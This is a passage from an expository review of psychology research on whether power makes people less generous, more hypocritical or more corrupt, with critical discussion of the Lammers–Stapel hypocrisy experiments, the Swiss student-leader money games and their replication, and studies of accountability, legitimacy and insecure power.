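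The average conceals a large difference between public and private behavior. When others could see what participants did, the powerful were 0.75 standard deviations more generous than the powerless. When nobody could see, they were 0.37 standard deviations less generous, although the interval just includes zero. This may be because powerful people care more about looking generous than being generous.

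But this split rests on only ten visible and thirteen hidden effects. Zhu and colleagues also seem to have counted two experiments twice, once from an unpublished work by Yang Chi and once from an article by Yang and colleagues, since the group sizes and proportions of women are identical. These entries account for four of the ten visible effects, including the three largest. In the list of individual results, more than a dozen effects have a minus sign next to an entirely positive interval, so either the sign or the interval must be wrong. The exact figures therefore deserve little trust, and even the overall result needs checking.

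The other two meta-analyses link power to misconduct. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles on power and status, where status means the respect a person has from others. Power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, found a correlation of 0.19 between power and harmful ways of pursuing one's goals, such as cheating, aggression and corruption. At that strength, about 56 in 100 people with above-average power would show above-average harmful behaviour. The results varied so much between studies that power is probably associated with less harm in some settings. Xuhua Wei worked on both meta-analyses, so they are not fully independent.

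Wei and Jiao also separated objective power, such as rank or a chief executive's authority, from people's sense of power. Objective power had a correlation of only 0.09 with approach behaviour, harmful and harmless combined, compared with 0.23 for sense of power. They also count perspective-taking as a harmless approach behaviour, which power is supposed to increase. Galinsky and colleagues had expected power to reduce it, and a theory that can accommodate both results is hard to refute.

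All four meta-analyses could be right, because they measured different things. People can feel cheerful and bold without becoming less helpful, and a manager who pads his expenses can also give generously to charity. A correlation also doesn't show that power came first. In a typical workplace survey, employees rate how powerful they feel and how they behave. A brash employee may report having a lot of influence and getting into a lot of quarrels, even though a promotion would have changed neither. This could explain why felt power shows stronger correlations than rank does, and why those correlations look stronger than the effects in experiments that assign power at random.

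Publication bias makes the averages even harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues included 36 unpublished effects and found no significant difference between them and the published ones, which is reassuring for their question. Wei and Jiao estimate that it would take 6,971 missing studies with no effect to overturn their result on harmful behaviour, so the whole correlation is unlikely to be an artefact, but the true figure could still be much smaller than 0.19. Combining hundreds of small, exaggerated results produces a precise but exaggerated average. A researcher who finds Galinsky's 57-participant study in a leading journal but misses Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk's conference poster will count the E experiment as support for the theory.

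## Powerful people who judge others harshly and cheat more

Moral hypocrisy means holding other people to a stricter standard than oneself. A head teacher who suspends pupils for copying homework but copies her own annual report from a neighbouring school is a hypocrite. If she thought it was fine for anyone to copy, she would be just as dishonest, but not hypocritical.

Hypocrisy could help distinguish between explanations of why powerful people misbehave. Having more chances to cheat gives someone no reason to condemn other people's cheating more strongly. So if power makes people stricter with others and more lenient with themselves, opportunity alone is a poor explanation, and power has probably changed how they judge.

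Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010), in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, predicted that powerful people would judge others more harshly and cheat more themselves. They thought that powerful people feel entitled to set rules for others and to bend those rules themselves. They ran five experiments with a total of 338 Dutch students, about three quarters of them women.

### Dice rolls in a closed cubicle

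In the first experiment, 61 students wrote about a time when they had either high or low power, as in the E experiment. About half of them then entered a lottery with prizes of €100, €50 and €25. Each of these students rolled two ten-sided dice alone in a closed cubicle to get a number from 0 to 99, then reported it as the number of lottery tickets they had won.

Nobody else saw the dice, so nobody could tell whether a student who claimed 93 tickets had lied or just been lucky. But honest reports should average about 50, so if a group's average is well above 50, some of its members probably cheated.

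The other students rated how acceptable it is for people to overstate their travel expenses, and did not enter the lottery.

Students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than students who had recalled lacking it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4 times in 100. The first group also found padding expenses less acceptable than the second group did, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 times in 100, so it is not significant by the usual convention. Lammers and colleagues gave the averages only in a graph.

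Each group had only about fifteen students. Even if every student were honest, luck with the dice would make two groups of that size differ by more than ten tickets about a third of the time.

The experiment also had one group of students judge cheating and another group get the chance to cheat, so it could not show that any student condemned cheating and then cheated. The acts they judged and could commit were different, and a student might sincerely think that defrauding an employer is worse than inventing a dice roll in a psychology lab.

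### The same offence by oneself and by others

In the next three experiments, Lammers and colleagues compared judgements directly. They described a minor offence and asked some students how acceptable it would be to commit it themselves, and others how acceptable it would be for someone called Renee, Kim or Chris to commit it. Students answered on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable).

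They also varied how they created power. In one experiment they randomly assigned students to be "prime minister" or "civil servant" in a simulated bureaucracy and told the prime ministers they could direct the civil servants. In another they again had participants recall an experience of power. In the last, students solved a word-search puzzle meant to bring high or low power to mind without their noticing.

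| Offence | Source of power | Students | Powerful: own / others' | Powerless: own / others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding when late for an appointment | Assigned role | 42 | 7.63 / 6.33 | 7.23 / 7.33 |
| Not declaring spare-time wages for tax | Recalled power | 88 | 7.57 / 6.63 | 6.84 / 7.70 |
| Keeping a stolen bike that the thief abandoned | Word puzzle | 42 | 4.43 / 2.93 | 3.16 / 4.70 |

In all three experiments, powerful students judged their own offence more leniently than the same offence by someone else. Powerless students judged speeding about equally in both cases, but on taxes and the bike they were harder on themselves than on others. Lammers and colleagues had not expected this and called it "hypercrisy".

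These experiments are better evidence that power makes people harsher on others than that it makes them more lenient with themselves. Powerful students rated other people's offences between 1.0 and 1.8 points less acceptable than powerless students did, but rated their own only 0.4 to 1.3 points more acceptable. Most groups rated the acceptability of speeding and tax dodging around 7 out of 9, so these students hardly thought of them as wrong.

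There was again no control group. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people tend towards hypocrisy by default, out of self-interest. If so, students who recalled having power may have judged much as they normally would, while thinking about powerlessness may have made the others unusually hard on themselves.

In the fifth experiment, 105 students recalled having high or low power that they felt was deserved or undeserved, then answered the question about the bike. Those who recalled deserved high power rated keeping it at 6.90 for themselves and 5.09 for others. Those who recalled undeserved high power rated it at 3.87 for themselves and 6.00 for others. Neither low-power group showed a significant difference.

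This fits the idea that entitlement causes the hypocrisy. But the experiment split 105 students into eight groups of about thirteen, and averages from groups that small vary a lot by chance. In the puzzle experiment, powerful students rated keeping the bike themselves at 4.43, about two and a half points lower than students with deserved power did here, though differences in method may explain part of that gap.

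### Who collected the data

Diederik Stapel, the second author, was a leading Dutch social psychologist and a dean at Tilburg University until three young researchers reported him in August 2011. Tilburg appointed a committee led by the psycholinguist Willem Levelt to investigate, and the universities of Groningen and Amsterdam, where Stapel had worked before, appointed their own.

In their interim report, *Interim-rapportage inzake door prof. dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (2011), the committees described Stapel's usual method. He would plan a study in detail with a student or colleague, down to the questionnaires, but nobody filled them in. Stapel made up the answers, which mostly confirmed the predictions. He also offered colleagues data he claimed to have had lying around for years.

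The committees eventually established fraud in 55 publications, according to *Levelt* (2012), an article in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers. Levelt (2013) reports serious evidence of fraud in another ten papers and says the committees examined 137 publications.

The Levelt Committee cleared the hypocrisy paper of fraud. *Psychological Science*, which published it, retracted two other papers by Stapel after the investigation. The notice, *Retraction of "The Secret Life of Emotions"*, lists the hypocrisy paper among three in which the committee found "no evidence of fraudulent data or practices".

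The evidence about Joris Lammers, the first author, supports the same conclusion. He wrote his dissertation under Stapel's supervision, but the Groningen committee had no reservations about it. The committee placed it among the dissertations where Stapel was supervisor only on paper or where the student had controlled all the data from beginning to end. Lammers said that he had worked independently of Stapel and collected all the data for his doctorate himself, according to Callaway's November 2011 report for *Nature*, *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist*.

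That statement covers the dissertation, which is a separate work from the hypocrisy paper. Lammers posted a wider statement on his university web page in October 2011. According to Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011), he wrote that he had gathered all the data reported there himself or had personally overseen their collection, for example by students. He had left off one article he was unsure about. Univers compared the page with a list of Stapel's publications and found that the missing article was about power and income in existing relationships. The hypocrisy paper was therefore presumably among those Lammers vouched for. He told Univers that he only wanted to inform people before they started asking, and took the statement down a day or so after posting it.

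So Lammers or students working under him, rather than Stapel, probably collected the data. The evidence for this is partly Lammers's own word, but the committee had reason to suspect any paper Stapel had co-written and still cleared this one.

### Honest data can still mislead

A committee that looks for fraud does not test whether a finding replicates. The same notice cleared a 2009 paper by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, but *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* reproduced only part of that paper's first result.

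The hypocrisy experiments have the same weaknesses as the original E experiment. In the table's three comparisons, the powerful students' double standard is 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for an effect of writing a short essay, solving a puzzle or briefly playing prime minister. Large, careful tests of recalled power have tended to find effects near zero.

The run of successes is also statistically suspicious. Suppose each of the five experiments had a 60 percent chance of finding the predicted pattern, which is generous for groups this small. All five would then succeed only about 8 times in 100. The true effect may be very large, or Lammers and colleagues may have been lucky. Less successful experiments or analyses may also have gone unreported, which was common in psychology at the time and which few researchers considered dishonest.

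The paper also contains statistical errors. Lammers and colleagues had 88 students for the tax question, but the figures they reported for the main test imply 72. For the stolen bike they had 42, but the figures imply 74. The bike error looks like a typo, since the reported effect size fits 42 students. The tax discrepancy is harder to explain. These errors suggest that nobody checked the statistics closely before publication, but they don't suggest fraud.

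In their 2017 work on ease of recall, Lammers and other colleagues asked a similar question about speeding and found that recalling power made no significant difference overall. They did not ask separately about other people's speeding, so the result does not test the double standard.

### Rich drivers and people in the middle

The best-known work on bad behaviour among the rich is by Paul Piff and colleagues, who in 2012 linked high social class to cutting off other cars and pedestrians and to lying in negotiations. People often cite it as evidence that power corrupts.

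Wealth is a weak stand-in for power, though. A retired dentist with three million dollars may have no power over anyone, while a prison guard on a modest salary has a great deal. At a crossing, the driver of a new Mercedes has no more power over a pedestrian than the driver of a rusty van. If the Mercedes driver is less considerate, it might be because a $200 fine hurts him less (an effect of opportunity) or because he was always pushy and that helped make him rich (selection). Researchers watching traffic cannot randomly assign people to be rich, and they have to infer a driver's wealth from the car.

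Wealth and power can vary separately, as they did in a related 2013 experiment by Stéphane Côté, Piff and Robb Willer. Each of 91 online participants, whatever their income, had the same power to divide lottery chances among four other people. The participant could take up to five experimental dollars from one member of the group. Every dollar taken gave two dollars to each of the three others and none to the participant. People with higher incomes took more, unless the researchers had first asked them to imagine how the person losing the money felt.

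But every participant had the same power over the unlucky person, whatever they earned. Taking the money also gave the group six times what that person lost, so many people would call it the right choice. The experiment is evidence about how richer people weigh one person's loss against other people's gain, and they may do this without being corrupt.

Even this result is uncertain. In *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement*, Babcock, Li and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment twice, with plans registered in advance and advice from Côté. The effect of empathy did not appear among the first 226 people, but a pattern like the original did among the next 295. The combined results were consistent with an effect as large as first reported or one close to zero. The median household in both samples earned between $35,001 and $50,000 a year, so "high class"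 mostly means financially comfortable, and hardly anyone in the samples would have been powerful.

Comparing only the top with the bottom may also miss how people in the middle behave. In *The Psychological Experience of Middle-Power in Social Hierarchies*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Galinsky, Anicich (2016) reports that people who regularly deal with both superiors and subordinates, such as shift managers, behaved more ethically than people above or below them.

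If this is right, promoting someone from the bottom to the middle would improve their conduct, and promoting them again would undo the gain. Acton's claim that more power corrupts more would then hold only in the upper half of the hierarchy. Anicich also reviewed 557 earlier studies of hierarchy and found that only 30 gave any information about the middle. Ten of those showed a clear curve. Researchers may be more likely to report the middle when something interesting happens there, so the share among hierarchies in general is probably lower than a third. The finding about ethics comes from a single dissertation, so it is best treated as a hypothesis until independent teams confirm it.

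### How much of the hypocrisy claim survives

The hypocrisy experiments have to be discounted heavily because they were small, found large effects and had no control group, though they need not be dismissed as fabricated. They still support a reasonable suspicion that feeling powerful makes people quicker to condemn others, and a weaker one that it makes them easier on themselves. The evidence that it makes them cheat is one set of dice rolls by about thirty students.

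Even without the paper, one could think that powerful people behave worse, for instance because Wei and Jiao found a correlation between power and harmful behaviour. But that correlation doesn't show hypocrisy, since a manager who pads her expenses may or may not condemn others who do the same. A better test of hypocrisy would first ask everyone what they think of people who cheat in a particular way. Some weeks later, it would give some of them real power over others, give a control group none, and give everyone the same private chance to cheat in that way.

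## Student leaders who divided real money

Bendahan and colleagues wanted to test real power rather than memories of power, so they let some business students in Switzerland decide how much money others in the same room would earn. In the first of two studies, they recruited 478 students from three classes and randomly appointed 162 as leaders, while the rest were followers with no say.

Each leader had either one or three followers and made one anonymous decision. Some leaders could choose from three ways of dividing the money, while others had a fourth option. The table shows what each person received in points, with 100 points worth $5.60.

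| Option | Leader | One follower | Each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (some leaders only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The leaders saw a default and numbered alternatives, which were not labelled "prosocial" or "antisocial". Compared with the default, the antisocial option gave the leader 50 more points and cost the followers 60 in total. The very antisocial option tripled both figures. Leaders who took money therefore reduced the group's total, because they gained five points for every six their followers lost.

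The researchers estimated that leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of choosing an antisocial option. The chance was 61 percent for leaders with three followers, 59 percent for those with a fourth option, and 78 percent for those with both.

These are large differences, but the study had no powerless group for comparison. Even the weakest leaders had complete control over their follower's pay. Ninety other students rated the power of such leaders on a 7-point scale, giving the weakest an average of 4.7 and the strongest 5.8. The study therefore tests Acton's claim that more power corrupts more, but it can't show whether the weakest leaders took more than they would have without being leaders.

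### Fifteen decisions and a stated standard

In the second study, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81 percent chose the default, 16 percent the prosocial option and 3 percent the antisocial one. The researchers told everyone the results before the game began, so leaders who took the antisocial option knew they were breaking a standard that nearly all the students had endorsed.

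The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions each, in three stages of five. At first, every leader had one follower and could raise their own pay from 100 to 150 points by cutting the follower's from 70 to 10 (100 points were worth $2). In the second stage, the researchers gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers. In the third, they also gave these leaders a very antisocial option, which paid the leader 250 points and left each of the three followers with 10. The other 96 leaders had one follower and the same options throughout.

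The means and correlations in the paper imply roughly the following numbers of antisocial choices out of five.

| Stage | What changed for the 72 leaders | The 72 leaders | The other 96 leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | Two more followers | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | A very antisocial option | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Leaders whose power grew took more as the game went on, while the others hardly changed. About three quarters of the increase came in the third stage, when the fourth option appeared. The increase in the second stage was small, and chance alone would produce one that large about 6 times in 100. The new option is the simpler explanation for this pattern, though the leaders may instead have needed time to get used to having more followers.

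Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not choose the antisocial option, 81 percent of those with growing power chose one at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of the others. Part of this gap is not due to the added power, because the 72 leaders whose power grew had by chance already taken more in the first stage, when everyone had the same power (see the table). The increase over time is better evidence of power's effect.

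Among the leaders who gained no extra power, 53 percent still broke their own standard within ten decisions. Before the researchers appointed any leaders, everyone played a game in which one player could trust another with money. In that game, 58 percent of the future leaders chose to keep everything if the other player trusted them. Many of these students took money when they had the chance, whether or not they were leaders, as the opportunity explanation predicts.

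### Honesty and testosterone

Several weeks before the game, the students had completed a personality questionnaire that measured honesty. Leaders who scored higher on honesty took less in the first stage. But Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that added power affected them less than it affected other leaders, and concluded that honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power".

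Honest leaders still tended to take less in the third stage, where the correlation between honesty and antisocial choices was −0.22, compared with −0.30 in the first. An organisation would therefore do better to appoint honest people. The study included only 72 leaders whose power grew, so it could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

The researchers also measured testosterone in the students' saliva. Added power led to more antisocial choices among leaders with low testosterone, but its estimated effect was more than twice as strong among those with high testosterone. Because the researchers did not give anyone testosterone, a trait that often goes with it, such as dominance, might explain this difference instead of the hormone itself.

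The men also had on average more than five times as much testosterone as the women, so comparing high with low testosterone largely means comparing men with women. The pattern did not differ significantly between the sexes, but 168 leaders are too few to be confident that there was no difference. Grosch, Mueller and Rau (2025) provide a little evidence against explaining the result by sex alone. They studied leaders' dishonesty in teams and found no significant difference between how men and women responded to being randomly appointed.

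PsyPost describes a separate experiment with 206 people. It avoids the problem by comparing people with others of their own sex. The researchers told some participants that they would be the "boss" in a group task. Those with high testosterone for their sex tended to become more narcissistic and corrupt when they had power. This makes the testosterone result plausible, but two studies of this size are too little evidence to justify choosing leaders by their hormone levels.

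### Could an unchanged person make the same choices?

Bendahan and colleagues think power changed the leaders. In their model, a leader's discomfort is proportional to the amount taken beyond the norm, and they kept the ratio of the leader's gain to the followers' total loss the same in every condition. A leader who refuses to gain 50 points when followers lose 60 should therefore also refuse to gain 150 when they lose 180, unless power has weakened the discomfort.

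But people may not feel discomfort in proportion to the total loss. When a leader has three followers instead of one, a loss of 60 points is only 20 for each, so a leader who thinks about how a typical follower will feel has less reason to hold back. Some of the discomfort may also come from acting selfishly at all, whatever the amount, in which case a large enough prize can outweigh it.

Suppose a leader called Anna minds a typical follower's loss half as much as she enjoys an equal gain for herself. She also feels $2 worth of discomfort whenever she makes a selfish choice. In the first study, she would choose as follows.

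- With one follower and three options, she could gain $2.80 while the follower lost $3.36. Her discomfort would be $1.68 plus $2, or $3.68, so she would refuse.
- With three followers, she could gain the same $2.80 while each follower lost $1.12. Her discomfort would be $2.56, so she would take the money.
- With one follower and the fourth option, she could gain $8.40 while the follower lost $10.08. Her discomfort would be $7.04, so she would take the money.

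Anna's character is the same in all three cases, though an observer might conclude that power had corrupted her. If enough leaders were like her, the first study could have produced the same pattern even if power had changed no one.

There is good evidence that many people think about the typical victim. Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2014), in *Us and Them*, asked 383 students in Munich to choose how much of a good to provide when one person would benefit and 1, 3, 6 or 40 others would pay. In some games the student choosing also gained. In most games, each payer's cost per unit stayed the same, so more payers meant a greater total cost.

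Students provided less when there were three payers instead of one. But they provided about as much with forty payers as with three, even though the total cost was more than thirteen times as high. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2016) summarizes a later version of the study with up to 32 payers and reports that about 65 percent of people ignored the size of the group in some way.

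The students in Munich cared somewhat more about three payers than about one, but unless they cared three times as much, dividing the same loss among three people would make it feel smaller. Schumacher and colleagues also included two games in which, as in the Swiss experiments, the total cost stayed fixed and each payer lost less as the group grew. They say the results fit the same explanation.

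The Munich experiment also provides some evidence that power over more people is not corrupting in itself. Students who could impose costs on forty people took no more from each person than those who could impose costs on three. The results show no sign of a corrupting effect, though the larger total harm may have held students back and hidden one.

Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that harm per person shrinks in their design. They compare this to leaders who raid public funds, where each taxpayer loses very little. The similarity makes the experiment more realistic, but it also supports the opportunity explanation, since a higher office often lets people take large sums without seriously hurting any one person.

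They also suggest a better test, in which a leader's choice about one follower stays exactly the same while the leader gains other followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then started treating that follower worse, neither a larger prize nor a smaller harm could explain it.

### A second team uses the same payoffs

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, the management researcher Laura Giurge and three colleagues used the same design with 445 students at another European university. They appointed 177 leaders at random and analysed 149 of them. Most of the 28 they excluded had given unreliable or inconsistent answers to a test of moral reasoning, or had been in groups so small that they were hardly anonymous.

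The following table compares how often leaders chose either antisocial option in the two experiments.

| Power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

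In both experiments, leaders with more options were more likely to choose an antisocial one. In the second, 51 percent of leaders with four options did so, compared with 25 percent of leaders with three. Similar shares of the two groups chose the milder antisocial option (29 and 25 percent), but another 22 percent of the leaders with four options chose the very antisocial one. The larger prize may have tempted people like Anna, who would have refused a smaller one.

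The experiments found different effects of having more followers. Bendahan and colleagues found that having three followers instead of one raised the chance of an antisocial choice by about 20 percentage points. In Giurge and colleagues' data, the rate of antisocial choices was slightly lower with three followers (36 percent) than with one (39 percent). Allowing for chance, their data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 13. The second Swiss study also found only a weak effect, so the first probably overestimated it.

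Giurge and colleagues suggest that session size might explain the difference. Their leaders sat in small groups, often of eight or fewer, whereas the leaders in the first Swiss study sat in a large class. The followers' helplessness may be more obvious in a small group, which could make leaders kinder. These leaders may also have taken less because they had just been thinking about moral dilemmas.

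These simple percentages are safer to rely on than the paper's own measure of self-interest, which scored the default as 1, the prosocial option as 2, the antisocial option as 3 and the very antisocial option as 4. On that scale, leaders who gave up money to help their followers counted as more self-interested than those who left the default alone. Leaders with three options also could not score 4, however selfish they were.

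This experiment appears to be the closest to a replication so far. More recent experiments have looked at other uses of power. For example, *Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) studied people who could punish others.

### Moral reasoning under power

Giurge's team also tested whether power changes how people think about moral questions unrelated to the money. After reading about their power but before dividing the money, leaders considered three dilemmas. In one, a doctor must decide whether to give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders rated twelve considerations for each dilemma and ranked the four most important.

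The scoring comes from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Kohlberg thought that people first reason from self-interest, then from what others approve of and what the rules require, and that some eventually reason from principles such as justice and the good of everyone. A leader's score was the weight they gave to principles, as a percentage of the total.

Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with three followers scored about six points lower than leaders with one. The average score was 39, with a standard deviation of 13, so the difference is nearly half a standard deviation. Having more payout options made no significant difference.

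These answers are better evidence than the leaders' division of the money that power changes people. Everyone answered the same questions and had nothing to gain from any particular answer, so opportunity cannot explain the difference.

But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more selfish reasoning, because a leader who thinks the doctor should simply obey the law also gets a lower score. The leaders weren't perfectly matched either. Those with three followers were more likely to be taking part for course credit as well as money, though the result remained when the researchers adjusted for this. These leaders also tended to be in larger groups in the sessions where the researchers recorded group size.

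Giurge and colleagues have only weak evidence that the drop in principled reasoning made leaders more self-interested. Having more followers did not make leaders take more overall. The indirect effect, through reduced principled reasoning, came from a statistical model that the researchers chose after earlier models had failed. That effect was no longer significant when they adjusted for age, gender, education and other background differences.

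They conclude that power increases self-interest both where people hold it and elsewhere, but this combines two separate effects. Having more followers changed how leaders reasoned about the dilemmas but did not make them take more money. Leaders did take more when they had more options, though this did not change their reasoning.

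## Power that is illegitimate, insecure or answerable to others

The student leaders in Switzerland divided the money anonymously, did not have to explain their choices, and kept their role until the game ended. People with power outside the laboratory are rarely in that situation. A head nurse may have to justify the rota to her staff, may suspect that she got the job because she is friends with the hospital director, and may lose it in the next reorganisation. Psychologists have tested whether power affects people differently when they have to answer for how they use it, feel that they don't deserve it, or could lose it.

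### Gambling with teammates' pay

In *Masters of the universe*, Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied people who invest for others and share in the profits but not the losses. In one of their three experiments, described by Big Think, 104 students expected to work in groups of six. The researchers told some students that they would be in charge and others that they would be working with teammates. While they waited for their groups, the students did what looked like a filler task. Each decided how much of the other five members' pay, €5 each, to invest. The invested money was equally likely to double or be lost. The investor's own €5 was safe, and the investor received a fee of 20 percent of any profit.

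If the fee came out of the profit, the teammates stood to gain 80 cents or lose a euro for every euro invested. Investing was then a mild form of corruption, because on average the teammates lost ten cents per euro and the investor gained ten cents without risking anything.

Before deciding, some students learned that they would have to explain to their teammates how they made the decision, while others learned that they would have to answer for the result. Among the students in charge, those who expected to answer for the result invested €14.62 on average, compared with €5.08 for those who expected to explain how they decided.

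Each student could invest between €0 and €25, so with these averages the standard deviation can't have been much above €11. The effect size is therefore at least about 0.8, which is very large. But the 104 students were divided into at least four groups, an average of at most 26 per group, and small studies often exaggerate effects.

Being in charge also led students to invest more, though this difference was much smaller. The difference is still some evidence for the change explanation, because everyone had the same choice at the same stakes. However, a worker who has to get along with five teammates has more reason to worry about losing their money than a boss does, so a person whom power hadn't changed might also invest more when in charge.

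An online experiment with 63 lawyers had similar results. Lawyers who described themselves as powerful were more willing to recommend a risky investment, and those who had to explain how they reached their decision were much less willing. The experiment did not assign power to the lawyers, so the bolder ones may have been bold before they became powerful.

### Why explaining a decision differs from answering for its result

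Suppose Ben and Carla each invest €20 of their teammates' money, and Ben wins while Carla loses. Teammates who look only at results will thank Ben and resent Carla, even though both made the same decision. Before the draw, each has an even chance of being thanked. Someone who has to explain the decision needs a reason that sounds acceptable to teammates whether their money doubles or is lost, and "I get a fifth of the profit" will not persuade them.

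The gap between €14.62 and €5.08 alone does not show whether explaining their decisions held people back or answering for results encouraged them to gamble. *Risk taking by agents* (Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann, 2014) included the comparison group needed to find out, people who answered to nobody. They chose riskier investments for someone else than investors chose for themselves. Accountability reduced this difference, and its effect depended on whether people answered for the decision or for the outcome.

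Holding people accountable for procedure has drawbacks that Pitesa and Thau's experiment could not detect, because in their task the cautious choice was also the best one for the group. A hospital manager who must defend every step may keep perfect records but turn down a promising treatment because it would be hard to justify if it failed. Judging people by results may work better where results depend mostly on skill and effort, but it works badly when luck decides the outcome or when the damage appears only after the person responsible has left.

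Some people also care less about procedure in the first place. *Perilous and unaccountable* (Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan, 2024) reports 13 studies, eight of them preregistered, with 26,880 observations. It found that dominant people, who get their way by being forceful, were more likely to take risks at others' expense because they put outcomes before processes, while people with prestige, whom others follow out of respect, were not. This supports a selection explanation wherever forceful people are more likely to be promoted.

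### Accountability and the most powerful leaders

Accountability seems to matter more for people who have more power. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and Wisse, 2012) found across three studies that powerful leaders served themselves less when they were accountable. Accountability made less difference to leaders with little power, perhaps because they already have to keep other people happy. The researchers created differences in power experimentally in some cases and measured existing differences in others.

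In apparent contrast, Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints*, argue that power makes people harder to influence. In the first of four studies, 256 students recalled having power, lacking power or going to a grocery store, and then considered an ethical dilemma with no clear answer. Some also saw invented figures showing that everyone else preferred the same option. Pitesa and Thau predicted that the figures would least sway those who recalled having power, reasoning that power directs people's attention to their own preferences. They report that all four studies support this idea, although the first relied on recalled power and the last on managers' own ratings of how powerful they felt.

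Both findings can be true, because following an example is different from having to answer to someone. A powerful person may ignore a code of conduct or the example of honest colleagues, but still be restrained by having to explain her expenses at an upcoming meeting. Corrupt colleagues should also influence her less than they would someone with less power. Similarly, Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2010), in *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior*, concluded from two experiments and a survey that power affects how much leaders rely on their own beliefs or on outside cues, but does not in itself determine whether they serve themselves. Audits of local governments test accountability where much larger sums are involved.

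### Power that feels undeserved

Two supermarket workers become shift supervisors on the same day. One gets the post after five years of good work, and the other gets it because the owner mixed up two names and does not want to admit it. They have the same authority, but the second supervisor may hesitate to use it.

Joris Lammers, Adam Galinsky, Ernestine Gordijn and Sabine Otten tested whether the effects of power depend on its legitimacy in *Illegitimacy Moderates the Effects of Power on Approach* (2008). In four experiments, people with legitimate power were more inclined than people without power to act and pursue rewards, including by taking risks. When the power was illegitimate, this difference disappeared or reversed.

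To vary power and legitimacy, the researchers had some participants recall an experience, exposed others to words related to power, and assigned others to roles. The assigned roles provide the best evidence, because findings based on recalled power have held up poorly in large replications. Remembering undeserved power is also likely to embarrass people, and embarrassment alone might make them hesitate.

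Lammers later reported a similar pattern for moral judgement in the hypocrisy paper, where only people with deserved power were more lenient with themselves than with others. The two papers suggest that feeling entitled to power encourages people to use it. That could be good or bad, since a supervisor who feels she doesn't deserve her position may not steal stock but may also fail to stop a colleague who does.

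If Lammers and colleagues are right, experiments that assign power at random may understate its effect. Leaders chosen by lottery have little reason to think they earned the position. An elected mayor or a promoted manager has more reason to feel entitled, and so may change more than a student who became a leader by chance. But a lottery can seem fair, so some students may consider their power legitimate.

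Outside the laboratory, illegitimacy is probably a weak restraint. Its effect should depend on whether power holders feel that they don't deserve their power, and they have a strong motive to persuade themselves that they do. For example, a general who seizes the presidential palace can tell himself that the country needed saving.

### Power that can be lost

People who might lose their power could become more careful, to protect it, or more reckless, because of stress. Experiments support both possibilities.

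*Power, testosterone, and risk-taking* (Ronay and von Hippel, 2010) cites 2007 experiments by Jon Maner and three colleagues in which the effect of power on risk-taking depended on how much people wanted power. In the first experiment, being assigned to a position of power led people who cared little about power to take more risks, but led people who wanted it a great deal to take fewer.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied whether participants could lose the position. People who strongly wanted power were cautious only when they might lose it. When they would keep it whatever they chose, they took more risks, as did people who cared less about power. They therefore seem to have been cautious in order to keep the position. This is especially relevant to politicians and executives, since people who compete for years to reach such jobs presumably want power more than most.

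Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011), in *Something to lose and nothing to gain*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their four studies compared powerful and powerless people whose positions were secure with those whose positions could change. People with insecure power took more risks than people with secure power. Among people without power, those with no prospect of gaining it took more risks than those who might. The tasks included making a decision about an organisation's future, playing blackjack, and pumping up a balloon that might burst.

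They attribute this to stress. *Power and Risk* (Jordan, 2012), a commentary on the research, reports that hearts beat faster among people in insecure powerful roles and in secure powerless ones. Jordan compares them with the primates that the biologist Robert Sapolsky studied, whose top-ranking males behaved more riskily when the hierarchy was unstable. A faster heartbeat is weak evidence of stress by itself, since excitement can also cause it. But Jordan and colleagues also put people under stress directly and found that they took more risks, which makes the explanation more convincing.

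The two sets of experiments may differ because insecure power encourages caution when a bad gamble could make people lose their position. A prime minister with a small lead in the polls has good reason to avoid a gamble that could lose her the election. If she is already ten points behind, caution will not save her, but a gamble might. Maner's team linked people's choices to whether they kept their power, so caution made sense. Insecurity that has little to do with a person's choices might just add stress. No experiment has shown that this explains the difference. The results may also differ because Maner's team found caution only in people who strongly wanted power, while Jordan and colleagues' main comparison did not separate those people from everyone else.

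Feenstra, Jordan and colleagues (2017) partly replicated the stress finding among Chinese managers. The effect of power on stress again depended on how secure that power was, but the pattern varied with how strongly managers favoured hierarchies in which some groups dominate others. The study measured stress at work, not risk-taking, so the claim that insecure power makes people reckless still rests mainly on the 2011 laboratory studies.

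### Defensive aggression and the uses of insecurity

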